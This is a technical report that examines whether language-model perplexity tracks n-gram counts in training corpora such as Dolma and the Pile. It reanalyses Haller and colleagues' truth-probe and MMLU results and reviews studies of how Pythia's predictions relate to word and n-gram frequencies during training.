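A researcher who uses perplexity as a stand-in for counts often wants to place single statements, but the twelve points are averages over whole versions of a dataset. Let $r_b$ be the correlation between the version averages and $r_w$ the correlation among statements within a version. If differences between versions make up a share $\eta^2$ of the variance in both measures, the correlation across all statements is

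$$r = \eta^2 r_b + (1-\eta^2)\, r_w$$

With $r_b = -0.69$ and a share of 10%, the overall correlation is −0.07 if the measures are unrelated within each version, and −0.79 if their correlation within versions is −0.8. Haller and colleagues report neither the share nor the correlation within versions, so the correlation across single statements could be much weaker than the correlation across averages, or somewhat stronger.

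Language models often prefer one of two sentences that state the same fact with the same words in a different order. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, gives the example of saying that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl or that Raúl has a sibling named Diego. A team led by Yuan He at Oxford counted how often the names in such sentences appear in Dolma and found that the preference tracked what the model had been exposed to in pre-training. Swapping the names is a more natural change of word order than Yoda speak, and the result supports a link between the corpus and a model's judgements about individual facts. But the team counted names, so the result doesn't show that perplexity tracks the counts of longer sequences.

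Haller and colleagues also don't say how they scored statements with no matching 6-grams, for which the log-average count is undefined. Leaving these statements out would make the noisiest versions look more familiar than they are, because only statements with surviving matches would remain. Adding a small constant to every count would give all the unmatched statements the same low score, and the size of the constant would affect the correlation.

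### The corpus behind the counts

Haller and colleagues probably did not search exactly the same text that OLMo 7B was trained on. According to the corpus documentation, *Dolma* (2024), Ai2 trained the original OLMo 7B on a sample of about 1.9 trillion tokens from version 1.5 of the corpus. Version 1.7, released in April 2024 for a later model, has new sources, stricter quality filters and a step that removes near-duplicate documents.

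Haller and colleagues name only "Dolma" in reporting the correlation, but their 2025 study most likely used version 1.7. The counts came from the infini-gram search service, which has a full index only for that version of Dolma, according to its *API Endpoint*. In infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024), the developers announced that index in June 2024 and said they would retire the one for version 1.6 in July. Elsewhere in their appendix, Haller and colleagues also mention the training data of OLMo-2 13B as a reference corpus, which has its own index.

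The two Dolma versions overlap, and a common English phrase should be common in both, but they still differ substantially. About 36% of the tokens in version 1.7 come from sources that Ai2 marks as new, although some of these also draw on the open web or public code. Removing duplicates also lowers the counts of text that many sites copy. These differences are more likely to have weakened the correlation than created it.

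The measures also divide text into different units. Infini-gram's index of Dolma uses Llama-2's tokens, while OLMo has its own vocabulary. Infini-gram has indexed one sample of 13 million Dolma documents both ways, and the sample contains 9.2 billion Llama-2 tokens or 8.0 billion OLMo tokens. A 6-gram in the index is therefore slightly shorter, on average, than six of the tokens used to calculate OLMo's perplexity. A misspelt word often splits into several tokens, and the two vocabularies may split it differently.

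The choice of OLMo 7B Instruct is a more avoidable problem, because its perplexities also reflect instruction tuning. Haller and colleagues also tested OLMo 7B Base, which is only pre-trained and so better suited to the comparison, but they don't report the correlation for it.

### Truth becomes harder to detect on both scales

Haller and colleagues then asked whether replacing perplexity with counts would change their main finding. To summarise how quickly true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less familiar, they fitted a straight line to each model's AUC across the altered versions against average perplexity. For OLMo 7B Instruct, they also fitted a line against the log-average count. A negative slope for perplexity or a positive slope for counts means that separation declines as familiarity falls.

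The slopes had the expected signs. By counts, the slope was 0.36 for P(True) and 0.91 for the non-linear probe. The appendix describes these as steeper than the perplexity-based slopes, for which it gives −0.64 and −0.46. On those figures, only the non-linear probe's slope is steeper, since 0.36 is smaller than 0.64. More importantly, −0.64 and −0.46 match the values reported in the main text for Llama 3.1 8B, a different model. The full results include OLMo 7B Instruct's own slopes:

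| Method | OLMo by counts | OLMo by perplexity | Figure used for comparison in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.36 | −0.54 | −0.64 |
| Non-linear probe | 0.91 | −1.37 | −0.46 |

For the same model, both methods have shallower slopes when unfamiliarity is measured by n-gram counts than by perplexity. Truth becomes harder to detect in unfamiliar text on either measure, but the claim that the decline is more pronounced with counts does not hold.

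It is also unclear what the sizes of the slopes mean. Haller and colleagues call them standardised. With one predictor, the standardised slope is normally

$$\beta = b \times \frac{s_x}{s_y} = r$$

where $b$ is the raw slope, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the predictor and the outcome, and $r$ is their correlation. Such a slope can't be below −1 or above 1. The reported −1.37 therefore isn't a correlation, and neither is Llama 3.1 70B's slope of −5.30 on the exam questions of MMLU.

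Pooling several models before standardising could explain this. Suppose that, across the altered versions, one model's average perplexity has a standard deviation of 20, its AUC has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between them is −0.5. Its AUC then falls by 0.0025 for each unit of perplexity. If the standard deviations across all the models together are 60 for perplexity and 0.1 for AUC, the standardised slope is −1.5. Haller and colleagues don't explain their scaling. If they pooled ten models for perplexity but had only one for counts, the two columns for OLMo wouldn't be on the same scale, and even the corrected comparison of steepness would be doubtful.

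The count-based slope is 67% of the perplexity-based slope for P(True) and 66% for the non-linear probe. Both ratios are close to 0.69, the correlation between the two measures. If the scales are comparable, one would expect a ratio of 0.69 if counts added no information about AUC beyond what perplexity provides. But the perplexity-based slopes have standard errors of 0.13 and 0.17, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

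Matching signs are weaker evidence than they may seem that one measure can replace the other. Adding typos lowers counts, raises perplexity and makes a statement harder to understand. AUC would therefore fall as any quantity that grows with the damage increases, including the number of typos. Both measures could follow this decline in the expected direction and still rank two clean sentences differently by familiarity.

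Some models showed little or no decline. With the non-linear probe, Gemma-3 4B had a slope of only −0.07 on the True-False statements. On MMLU, the slopes for both Gemma models were slightly positive but no larger than their standard errors. A model that starts with a low AUC also has less room to fall. Haller and colleagues therefore left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes. It began at 0.59 on True-False, while the 8B and 70B models began at 0.96 and 0.98.

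### Translation and the cost of changing language

For Llama 3.1 8B, typos, punctuation noise and Yoda speak lowered AUC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. But translating the True-False statements into French or Spanish made true and false ones much harder to separate, even though their average perplexity was about the same as in English.

Haller and colleagues conclude that a model's representation of truth can degrade even while a statement stays relatively close to its training data. That is plausible for Llama 3.1, whose training data included French and Spanish. Errors in the machine translation could also have contributed to the degradation, because a mistranslated city or animal name may make a statement labeled "true" false while leaving it fluent. Keeping the probe on the layer that had worked best for English could have contributed too.

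Llama's training corpus is closed, so outsiders can't count the translated 6-grams in it. Researchers could count them in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, and there is good reason to expect n-gram frequency and perplexity to disagree there. Ai2 lists English as Dolma's only language, although a web corpus of trillions of tokens is bound to contain some French. The expected disagreement is an inference, because Haller and colleagues report no separate counts for the translations.

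Suppose that 1% of the corpus is French, and that a French phrase is as common within the French text as its English equivalent is within the English text. By the chain rule,

$$\log P(\text{phrase}) = \log P(\text{French}) + \log P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{French})$$

The first term on the right is $\log 0.01$, or −4.6 in natural logarithms. This term applies to every French 6-gram, so the average log count is about 4.6 lower than for the English statement. This means the French phrases occur about a hundredth as often.

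A French translation can be a hundred times rarer than the English statement by its counts, yet have only modestly higher perplexity. The first French words are surprising because English was much more likely, but after them the model can predict the rest as French. For an ideal model, the hundredfold difference adds 4.6 nats to the statement's total surprisal, which perplexity averages over all the tokens. With 15 tokens, that is 0.31 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 36%. With 30 tokens, it is 0.15 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 17%.

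Tokenization could widen this gap. A vocabulary designed mostly for English often splits a French word into several pieces, and the later pieces may be easy to predict from the first, which would lower the average surprisal per token. But OLMo, unlike an ideal model, may have learned French poorly from the little French in its training data. In that case its perplexity would rise more, and the two measures would agree better.

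If the twelve points left out the translated versions, as guessed above, the correlation of −0.69 provides little evidence about text in other languages. If the translations were included, they could have made the correlation stronger or weaker, depending on how well OLMo predicts French and Spanish.

### Negation and what a retrained probe can learn

Negating the statements also left Llama's average perplexity unchanged. The two probes separated true from false statements as well as before, but P(True) did noticeably worse. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues take their result to mean that those probes were at fault and that the model's representation of truth is robust to negation.

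The retrained probes may have succeeded without combining each fact with its negation. In the negated dataset, every statement is a denial and every label has switched. If the activations for "Paris is not in France" still mainly reflect that Paris is in France, with little contribution from the word "not", a new probe can learn that the pattern that used to go with true statements now goes with false ones, and its AUC will be as high as before. This shortcut is less available to P(True), which requires the model to judge the denial itself, and that may be why its AUC fell.

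Inserting "not" into the middle of a statement probably would have lowered its n-gram counts, because it alters several 6-grams and people seldom write that a particular city isn't in a particular country. But "not" is a common word that fits easily after "is", so it adds little surprisal, and the words after it remain almost as predictable. A researcher using counts would therefore probably report that negation moves a statement away from the corpus, while one using perplexity would report no move. Haller and colleagues could have tested this with a separate count for the negated version, but they don't give one.

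## Fifty-seven exam subjects compared on both measures

Both measures respond to damage such as typos and reordered clauses, but it is harder to say whether they agree about clean text on different subjects. The last table in Haller and colleagues' appendix allows a comparison across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam.

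For each subject, the table lists the average perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the log-average 6-gram count, the average length of the text, and the slope of the non-linear probe's AUC against perplexity across the altered versions. The text is a question joined to one of its candidate answers. The table doesn't give a unit for length, but the figures fit a count of words. These are nine of the rows:

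| Subject | Perplexity | Log-average count | Length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 4.99 | 10.15 | 110.8 | −2.25 |
| High school US history | 6.34 | 7.84 | 215.0 | −1.80 |
| College mathematics | 6.53 | 6.80 | 38.4 | −0.19 |
| Global facts | 10.09 | 12.74 | 23.5 | −0.51 |
| Anatomy | 10.10 | 7.59 | 20.0 | −1.01 |
| Formal logic | 12.27 | 3.44 | 45.0 | −0.58 |
| Moral scenarios | 13.27 | 11.79 | 62.7 | −1.29 |
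| Electrical engineering | 19.29 | 4.27 | 18.6 | −0.20 |
| Moral disputes | 21.04 | 5.23 | 25.6 | −0.44 |

Haller and colleagues don't report correlations between these columns. The correlations and group averages below were calculated for this report from their published table. The two measures probably describe different corpora. Llama's training data is closed, so the n-gram counts must come from an open corpus, either Dolma or OLMo-2's training data, but the table doesn't specify which.

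### How closely the measures agree

Across the 57 subjects, perplexity and the log-average count have a correlation of −0.59, so a straight line accounts for about 35% of the variance. The approximate 95% interval, −0.74 to −0.39, is much narrower than the interval for the twelve altered versions of True-False. Using the logarithm of perplexity gives almost the same correlation, −0.57.

Two subjects, global facts and moral scenarios, account for much of the disagreement. They have by far the highest counts, but their perplexities are unremarkable. Without them, the correlation is −0.75, which accounts for 56% of the variance. The rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values without excluding any subjects, is −0.73 over all 57. The two measures therefore order the subjects in a fairly similar way, even though they probably describe different corpora. These are subject averages,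 and the measures may agree less well on single questions.

The agreement between the two measures is easy to understand at the extremes. Professional medicine has the lowest perplexity and the third-highest count. In Hendrycks and colleagues' sample question, a 63-year-old man "is brought to the emergency department", and his history, weight and vital signs follow in the standard phrases of medical case reports. Moral disputes has the highest perplexity and the tenth-lowest count. Its sample question is about Kamm's response to Sandel, an exchange that few texts discuss.

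Formal logic has the lowest count of all the subjects, but its perplexity is close to the middle of the ranking. The sample question is about the relation between $E \supset (F \cdot E)$ and $\sim E \cdot F$. The letters and connectives come from a short list, so a model has few options at each step, but they combine in many ways. With ten equally likely symbols at every step, perplexity is only 10, but there are a million possible 6-grams, and most will be rare in any corpus. Abstract algebra shows the same pattern less strongly, with a perplexity of 8.93 and a count score of 5.09.

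### A date may explain the two outliers

If the logarithms are natural, a score of 12.74 for global facts corresponds to about 340,000 occurrences per 6-gram, and 11.79 for moral scenarios to about 130,000. The average score over all subjects is 6.7, or about 800 occurrences. Questions about vaccination rates, or short stories about bad behaviour, seem very unlikely to consist of phrases that common.

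A few stock phrases could produce such scores, because the formula averages the counts before taking the logarithm. Every moral scenarios question starts by asking in which of two scenarios the main character does something clearly wrong. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reproduces the full opening, which ends with "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". The opening has 29 words, nearly half the average length of the subject's texts. The sample question for global facts begins "As of 2017".

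The dates may matter more than the rest of the wording. Infini-gram counts sequences of Llama-2 tokens, and Llama-2's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token and usually adds another for the space before a number, so the two words "of 2020" form a complete 6-gram. Suppose this 6-gram occurs 10 million times in the corpus, and a moral scenarios question contains 79 others that occur 1,000 times each. The average is then about 126,000, and its natural logarithm is 11.7, very close to the subject's score. Without the date, the score would be 6.9.

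The figure of ten million is invented but plausible. The three-token phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2.3 million times in one of infini-gram's corpora, and people write "of 2020" far more often. Much longer sequences can also be common. *The Pile* (2021) reports that the thousand most frequent 13-grams in Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, occur between 20,000 and 11 million times. Most are rows of punctuation, web formatting or boilerplate.

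The date would raise the count average more than a hundredfold but have little effect on perplexity. If a model predicted six of 85 tokens perfectly and the others had an average surprisal of 2.6, perplexity would fall by about 17%.

Anyone with the questions could test this hypothesis by deleting the dates and recounting, or by taking the logarithm of each count before averaging. If it is right, the correlation of −0.75 is a better guide than −0.59 to how well the measures agree on ordinary wording.

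### Familiar-looking subjects degrade faster

Haller and colleagues asked whether models learn some subjects more robustly than others, and whether those are the subjects the training data covers best. They judged coverage by perplexity and found that low-perplexity subjects were not more robust. They concluded that adding more text about a subject may do little to make a model's knowledge of it robust.

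Subjects that look more familiar degrade faster, whether familiarity is measured by perplexity or by the paper's own count column. The slope, which is more negative for subjects that degrade faster, has a correlation of +0.56 with perplexity and −0.48 with the log-average count. Leaving out global facts and moral scenarios strengthens these correlations to +0.58 and −0.62.

The paper's main finding, that truth becomes harder to detect as text becomes less familiar, comes from comparing altered versions of the same statements. The table compares different subjects, so its results don't contradict that finding. Even when a subject's usual wording is familiar, each alteration can make truth harder to detect by a larger amount than in a less familiar subject.

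Perplexity and n-gram counts lead to the same conclusion here, which is reassuring for a researcher who cannot search the corpus. The agreement doesn't show that familiarity causes the faster decline, because subjects also differ in other ways, most obviously length, that could affect all three columns.

### Length as a rival explanation

The slope has a correlation of −0.76 with length, stronger than its correlation with either measure of familiarity. Grouping the subjects makes the pattern clearer:

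| Average length | Subjects | Mean perplexity | Mean log-average count | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 words | 5 | 6.8 | 8.1 | −1.91 |
| 40 to 100 words | 11 | 9.5 | 7.6 | −0.88 |
| Under 40 words | 41 | 13.4 | 6.3 | −0.63 |

The five longest subjects are professional medicine, professional law and the three high school history subjects. The other 52 subjects have a mean slope of −0.69. History questions are long because they quote a source, such as the Act of Supremacy of 1534 or Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*, before asking about it. Haller and colleagues noticed that subjects with especially long texts degraded faster but saw no clear association with length overall. The five longest subjects account for much of the correlation, which falls to −0.42 among the other 52.

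Length also lowers perplexity, partly because a surprising first token counts for less in a longer text and partly because the earlier text helps the model predict what follows. After a paragraph about Henry VIII, for example, the model can use the topic, the period, the style and several names that are likely to recur. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) describes this as inference, in which the model uses the context as data to estimate hidden variables that govern the text. It can estimate them more precisely as it processes more of the text.

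In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the average surprisal of the next token changes with the amount of preceding context in long stretches of web text. With OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, surprisal was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, far beyond the length of an exam question. About half of the decline in the models' uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens predicted with near certainty, and the rest from a general shift towards lower uncertainty. Poetry had much higher surprisal than web text or Wikipedia and seemed to level off, so the size of the effect of context depends on the kind of text.

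Perplexity averages surprisal over the whole text, so this decline gives longer texts a lower perplexity. If the $k$th token has an average surprisal of $1.5 + 4/\sqrt{k}$ (in natural logarithms) in every subject, a text of 25 tokens has a perplexity of about 18, and one of 300 tokens about 7. These numbers are invented, but they show that length alone could produce a gap as large as the one between electrical engineering and US history.

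Studies of single sentences found the same tendency. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) scored well-written sentences from Wikipedia and found that perplexity fell with length and varied widely below 25 tokens. Many MMLU questions are not much longer than that. In a more extreme example, *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) put a long string of nonsense words before a short Chinese sentence, and perplexity dropped from 17.21 for the sentence alone to 5.85 for the whole text, although the nonsense did not make the text more familiar.

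The log-average count does not depend directly on context, because it treats every 6-gram the same wherever it occurs. Its correlation with length is only +0.26, compared with −0.46 for perplexity. For example, high school European history, the longest subject, has one of the eleven lowest perplexities, at 8.26, but its count score of 6.62 is close to the middle of the ranking.

Longer texts can still raise the count score indirectly, because they are more likely to include an extremely common phrase. Suppose one 6-gram in 300 occurs a million times and the others occur 100 times each. A passage of 300 6-grams that includes the common phrase once scores 8.1. A question of 20 6-grams usually scores 4.6, but one in fifteen contains the common phrase and scores 10.8, so the average across questions is about 5.0.

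### How much length explains

A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities would be related if a third stayed the same. For slope $s$, familiarity measure $f$ and length $l$, it is

$$r_{sf \cdot l} = \frac{r_{sf} - r_{sl}\,r_{fl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sl}^2)(1-r_{fl}^2)}}$$

Holding length constant in this way reduces the slope's correlation with perplexity from 0.56 to about 0.36, but changes its correlation with the count only from −0.48 to about −0.45. Leaving out the five long subjects gives similar correlations, 0.44 with perplexity and −0.48 with the count. So length explains part of the link between perplexity and robustness, but little of the link between counts and robustness.

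Even subjects of similar length can differ in slope. Anatomy, clinical knowledge, medical genetics and nutrition average about 20 words and have a mean slope of −0.97. Philosophy, management, human aging, conceptual physics and electrical engineering are about as short but have a mean slope of −0.33. The medical group looks more familiar on both measures, with a mean perplexity of 11.1 against 18.2 and a mean count score of 7.6 against 4.4. However, these groups are hand-picked, and world religions doesn't fit the pattern because it has a low count score of 4.86 but a slope of −0.70.

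Part of the remaining link may arise because Haller and colleagues calculated the slope of AUC against perplexity rather than against its logarithm. If an alteration adds 0.5 to the average surprisal, a perplexity of 5 rises by 3.2, while a perplexity of 20 rises by 13. The same loss of AUC then gives a slope four times as steep for the subject that began at 5. Low-perplexity subjects could look more fragile even if the alterations harmed all subjects equally. Counts would show some of this effect too, because they correlate with perplexity.

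The typos may exaggerate it in long texts, because their number doesn't depend on length. Five typos can damage a quarter of the words in a 20-word question but only about 2% of those in a 240-word one, so they probably raise a long text's perplexity very little. Punctuation noise increases with length, so the slope for a history subject, which has long questions, reflects a different mix of typos and punctuation noise than the slope for a subject with short questions.

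Differences in starting AUC partly weaken the association between low perplexity and rapid decline. College mathematics has a very low perplexity, but its slope is only −0.19 because the probe began at an AUC of 0.52 and had almost no room to fall. High school mathematics and high school physics both began at 0.59. But the medical subjects in the short comparison had more room to fall than the other group, because they began at 0.83 on average against 0.73.

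## Word-by-word predictions during training and across model sizes

MMLU subjects are hard to compare because their texts differ in length and because one common phrase can dominate a log-average count. Comparing n-gram frequency and perplexity word by word avoids both problems. For each word, the comparison uses the log-probability the model assigns and the log of the word's n-gram probability in the corpus. Both probabilities depend on context, so rare but predictable phrases no longer make the two measures disagree.

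*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) makes this comparison for 1,418 model instances, most of them checkpoints, which are copies that developers save partway through training. Agreement between the models and the corpus was closest soon after training began, when language models are still nearly useless. Among trained models, it was weaker in large ones than in small ones.

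### Ordinary words in new sentences

Most of the models belong to Pythia, a family that EleutherAI trained on the Pile in sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Michaelov and colleagues added two sizes of GPT-2 and 18 small models that they trained themselves on OpenWebText, another web corpus, using three architectures. For each model, they used infini-gram to calculate n-gram probabilities from the model's own training corpus, with n from 1 to 5. When n is 1, there is no context, so the n-gram probability is the word's frequency.

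The correlations come from about 78,000 words, each chosen at random from the fifth position or later in a different web sentence. None of these sentences occurs in either corpus, so no model could predict the words correctly by reproducing a memorised sentence, although shorter sequences within the sentences might be common.

The results of Michaelov and colleagues describe ordinary English prose, because their selection leaves out much of the text that an out-of-distribution (OOD) measure is meant to identify. They excluded sentences with a capitalised word after the first, which removed nearly all names. They kept only words that are a single token for every model, which removed most rare and misspelt words.

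### Backing off to shorter sequences

Many five-word sequences in new text never occur in the corpus, and Michaelov and colleagues dealt with these zero counts by back-off. If a sequence has a count of zero, the program drops the earliest word of the context, tries again with the shorter sequence, and multiplies the result by 0.4:

$$S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_i)}{\text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1})} & \text{if } \text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_i) > 0 \\[2ex] 0.4 \times S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+2} \ldots w_{i-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

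Suppose the text is "bowl of cold cucumber soup", and neither the full phrase nor "of cold cucumber soup" occurs in the corpus. If "cold cucumber" occurs 50 times and "soup" follows it 30 times, the ratio is 0.6. The program has backed off twice, so the score for "soup" is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.096. Each backoff adds about 0.9 to the word's surprisal in natural logarithms. The scores of all possible next words don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities, but they work about as well as properly smoothed probabilities when the corpus is large.

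Back-off also means that a "5-gram" score is often based on a shorter sequence. In the example, the score is a 3-gram probability with a penalty. Back-off happens more often when the corpus is less similar to the test text.

### Where the 98% comes from

Michaelov and colleagues then measured how well a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context could predict a model's log-probabilities. To measure similarity, they compared the word's embedding with the average embedding of the words before it. An embedding is a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways have similar embeddings. A linear regression found the weighted sum of the three quantities that came closest to the model's log-probabilities. Its $R^2$ is the share of their variance that the weighted sum accounts for.

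According to the abstract, the three quantities explain up to 98% of the variance, but this maximum occurs early in training. $R^2$ was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, at the checkpoints where word frequency had its strongest effect. It then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters and fell the most in the largest ones, although it stayed at or above 0.5. The typical error of the weighted sum is about 14% of the standard deviation of the log-probabilities when $R^2$ is 0.98, and about 71% when it is 0.5.

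Almost all of the agreement at the peak comes from single-word frequency. 5-gram probability had a weight slightly below zero in the regression during that phase, so the 98% is little evidence about longer sequences. For a fully trained large model, the figure of about one half may overstate the agreement with counts, because the regression also included similarity to the context, and $R^2$ would be the same or lower without it.

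Michaelov and colleagues repeated the regressions using OpenWebText frequencies for models trained on the Pile, and Pile frequencies for models trained on OpenWebText. The fit hardly changed. This suggests that researchers who can't search a model's training corpus can use counts from an open corpus instead and still describe the model fairly well, at least for ordinary English words. The test can't show whether the same is true of names, technical terms or other languages, where two corpora are more likely to differ.

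### From single words to longer sequences

Earlier research had found that models learn short sequences first. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that models match single-word frequencies too closely, then two-word probabilities, before moving away from both. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended this to sequences of up to five words. They trained five copies of a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, each with a different random starting point. The copies' similarity to a 1-gram model peaked after about 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the model on a batch of text. Their similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

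The models' output went through similar stages. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens they generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, they generally wrote coherent sentences.

Michaelov and colleagues found the same order of peaks in every kind of model they tested, and found that agreement with short n-grams declines as agreement with longer ones grows. In the regression, word frequency loses weight while 5-gram probability gains it, and then both change more slowly. Both weights change more in larger models. At the end of training, small models agree with long n-grams about as well as large models do, but agree more closely with short ones than large models do.

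In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) built 1-gram and 2-gram models from the Pile, used them to generate artificial text, and tested Pythia models on it throughout training. The Pythia models' predictions first improved and then got worse, as one would expect if the models had begun to rely on longer sequences that the artificial text lacks. Late in training, the predictions improved again and surpassed their earlier best, because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of a text while processing it.

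This late improvement makes perplexity a less reliable measure of unfamiliarity, because perplexity can fall without the text becoming more familiar. Text from a 2-gram model is mostly nonsense, and few of its longer sequences occur in any corpus, but a well-trained model can adapt to it within a single passage, which lowers the text's average surprisal. The effect should be small in a single short statement, which gives the model little to adapt to.

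### Surprisal and word frequency in 2026

In May 2026, Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, followed the link between surprisal and word frequency at 154 checkpoints of Pythia-70M. They used 15,155 metaphorical words in their original sentences. For each checkpoint, they counted how often each word had occurred in the part of the Pile that the model had processed so far. They also used a general estimate of word frequency in English, which combines several sources. These are some of the Spearman rank correlations between surprisal and rarity:

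| Training steps | Tokens processed | Frequency in the Pile | General frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 134 million | .679 | .623 |
| 128 | 268 million | .953 | .885 |
| 256 | 537 million | .866 | .792 |
| 512 | 1 billion | .778 | .730 |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | .705 | .679 |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | .629 | .597 |
| 8,000 | 17 billion | .606 | .578 |
| 143,000 (end) | 300 billion | .606 | .572 |

The peak comes after less than a thousandth of the training. At this stage, a model has learned which words are common but very little about which words follow which, so its surprisal is close to a measure of how rare each word is. A researcher who wanted to use perplexity as a stand-in for word frequency would do better with Pythia-70M after 128 steps than with the finished model.

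If both measures follow a normal distribution, the word with the higher surprisal is also the rarer one in about 91% of random pairs of words at the peak and about 71% at the end.

Almost all of the decline occurs in the first 2,000 steps, and little changes over the remaining 141,000. Momen and Zarrieß had the resources to follow only the smallest model through training. The regressions by Michaelov and colleagues lost accuracy for longer in the larger Pythia models, so the early levelling-off may occur only in small models.

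For the fully trained models, Momen and Zarrieß compared all eight sizes. The correlation with frequency in the Pile falls at every step up in size:

| Pythia model | Correlation of surprisal with rarity in the Pile |
|---|---|
| 70M | .606 |
| 160M | .573 |
| 410M | .507 |
| 1B | .489 |
| 1.4B | .474 |
| 2.8B | .462 |
| 6.9B | .445 |
| 12B | .438 |

The correlation with word frequency falls more slowly as models get larger. Increasing the parameters sixfold, from 70 million to 410 million, lowers it by about .10, while a further 29-fold increase, to 12 billion, lowers it by only .07. The correlation would probably be lower still for a much larger model, but nothing in the table suggests that it would vanish.

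Momen and Zarrieß were mainly interested in how novel people find metaphors. Word frequency predicted people's ratings better than surprisal did in every model and at every checkpoint. Novelty ratings correlated at .63 with rarity in the Pile, but with surprisal at only .45 for the finished 70M model and .31 for the 12B one. Surprisal came closest to the ratings after 128 training steps, which was also when it was most like word frequency. Momen and Zarrieß therefore warn that a strong correlation between surprisal and human judgements may be due to word frequency. Similarly, when perplexity predicts some behaviour of a model, the reason may be word frequency rather than the predictability of the wording.

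### Sentence completions and 5-grams from Wikipedia

Jacobs and Grobol (February 2026) found a similar effect of model size with longer sequences in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. They used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". At least 100 people had completed each sentence with a single word, and a word's cloze probability is the share of people who gave it. Jacobs and Grobol compared these answers with the probabilities given by Pythia and with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia, calculated with the same back-off method as Michaelov and colleagues.

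The rank correlation between Pythia's probabilities and the 5-gram scores was 0.57 for the 70M model and 0.44 for the 2.8B model. Over the same range, larger models generally came closer to people's answers, so lower agreement with counts does not indicate that a model's probabilities have become worse. Agreement falls partly because larger models can use context that a 5-gram cannot. In the sentence about bees, for example, "hated bees" helps predict the missing word but lies outside the four words that a 5-gram uses.

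Repetition in the training corpus also affected how closely the models' predictions matched n-grams. EleutherAI trained a second set of Pythia models on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, and their predictions agreed less with Wikipedia's 5-grams than those of the original models. The difference was largest in small models. A model trained on the same passages many times is more likely to reproduce their exact wording, which brings its probabilities closer to those calculated from n-gram counts.

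Back-off may explain why Jacobs and Grobol found a decline from 0.57 to 0.44, while Michaelov and colleagues found that large and small models agree about equally well with long n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues took most of their n-grams for Pythia from its own training corpus of about 300 billion tokens, whereas Jacobs and Grobol used Wikipedia, which is far smaller. Psychologists had also invented the unfinished sentences for experiments, so many of the five-word sequences must be missing from Wikipedia. When a sequence is missing, the score comes from a shorter one, and agreement with short sequences declines with model size. Jacobs and Grobol don't report how often their scores backed off, so this explanation remains untested.

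Their results for single words also differ from those of Momen and Zarrieß. Pythia's probabilities had a correlation of only 0.19 with word frequency. People had supplied all the candidate words, so even the rare ones fitted their sentences. When every candidate fits the context, frequency explains less of the variation in probability. The measured agreement therefore depends on the words sampled, as well as on the model and on n.

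### Which n-gram describes a prediction

No single value of n suits every prediction. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's stories, and compared the model's most probable next token with the predictions of n-gram rules. With back-off from one token of context, the rules matched the model 30% of the time. Agreement rose to 52.7% with up to four tokens and 56.7% with up to seven, and each additional token helped less than the one before.

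Nguyen then allowed more flexible rules, which could keep each token of the context, drop it, or treat it as a wildcard that matches any token. For example, after "the tired dog", one rule uses every place in the corpus where "the" is followed by any word and then "dog". This rule can make a prediction even if "the tired dog" never occurs in the corpus. The best rule for each prediction then agreed with the model 78% of the time, or 79% with another way of choosing the best rule. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

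These percentages are generous, because Nguyen chose the best of up to 378 rules after checking the model's predictions, and with that many rules some would match by luck. Nguyen therefore claims only that the rules describe the predictions, not that they explain them. The difference between 56.7% and 78% still suggests that much of what a model learns from its corpus involves patterns with gaps, which a count of exact consecutive tokens misses.

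Nguyen also trained five models that differed only in the order of their training data. For contexts frequent in the corpus, the models' predictions were close to the corpus ratios and to one another. For rare contexts, some predictions matched the ratios well and others hardly matched them at all. The perplexity of unusual text therefore depends partly on the particular training run, which is a reason to average it over several models where possible.

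Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency keeps a positive weight late in training, even when the regression includes 5-gram probability. They conclude that models give common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities warrant. But some of that weight may correct errors in the 5-gram probabilities rather than reveal a bias in the model. For example, if a four-word context occurs only three times in the corpus and a certain word follows it once, the 5-gram probability is 1/3. Three occurrences are too few for a reliable estimate, so a sensible one would also consider how common the word is in general.

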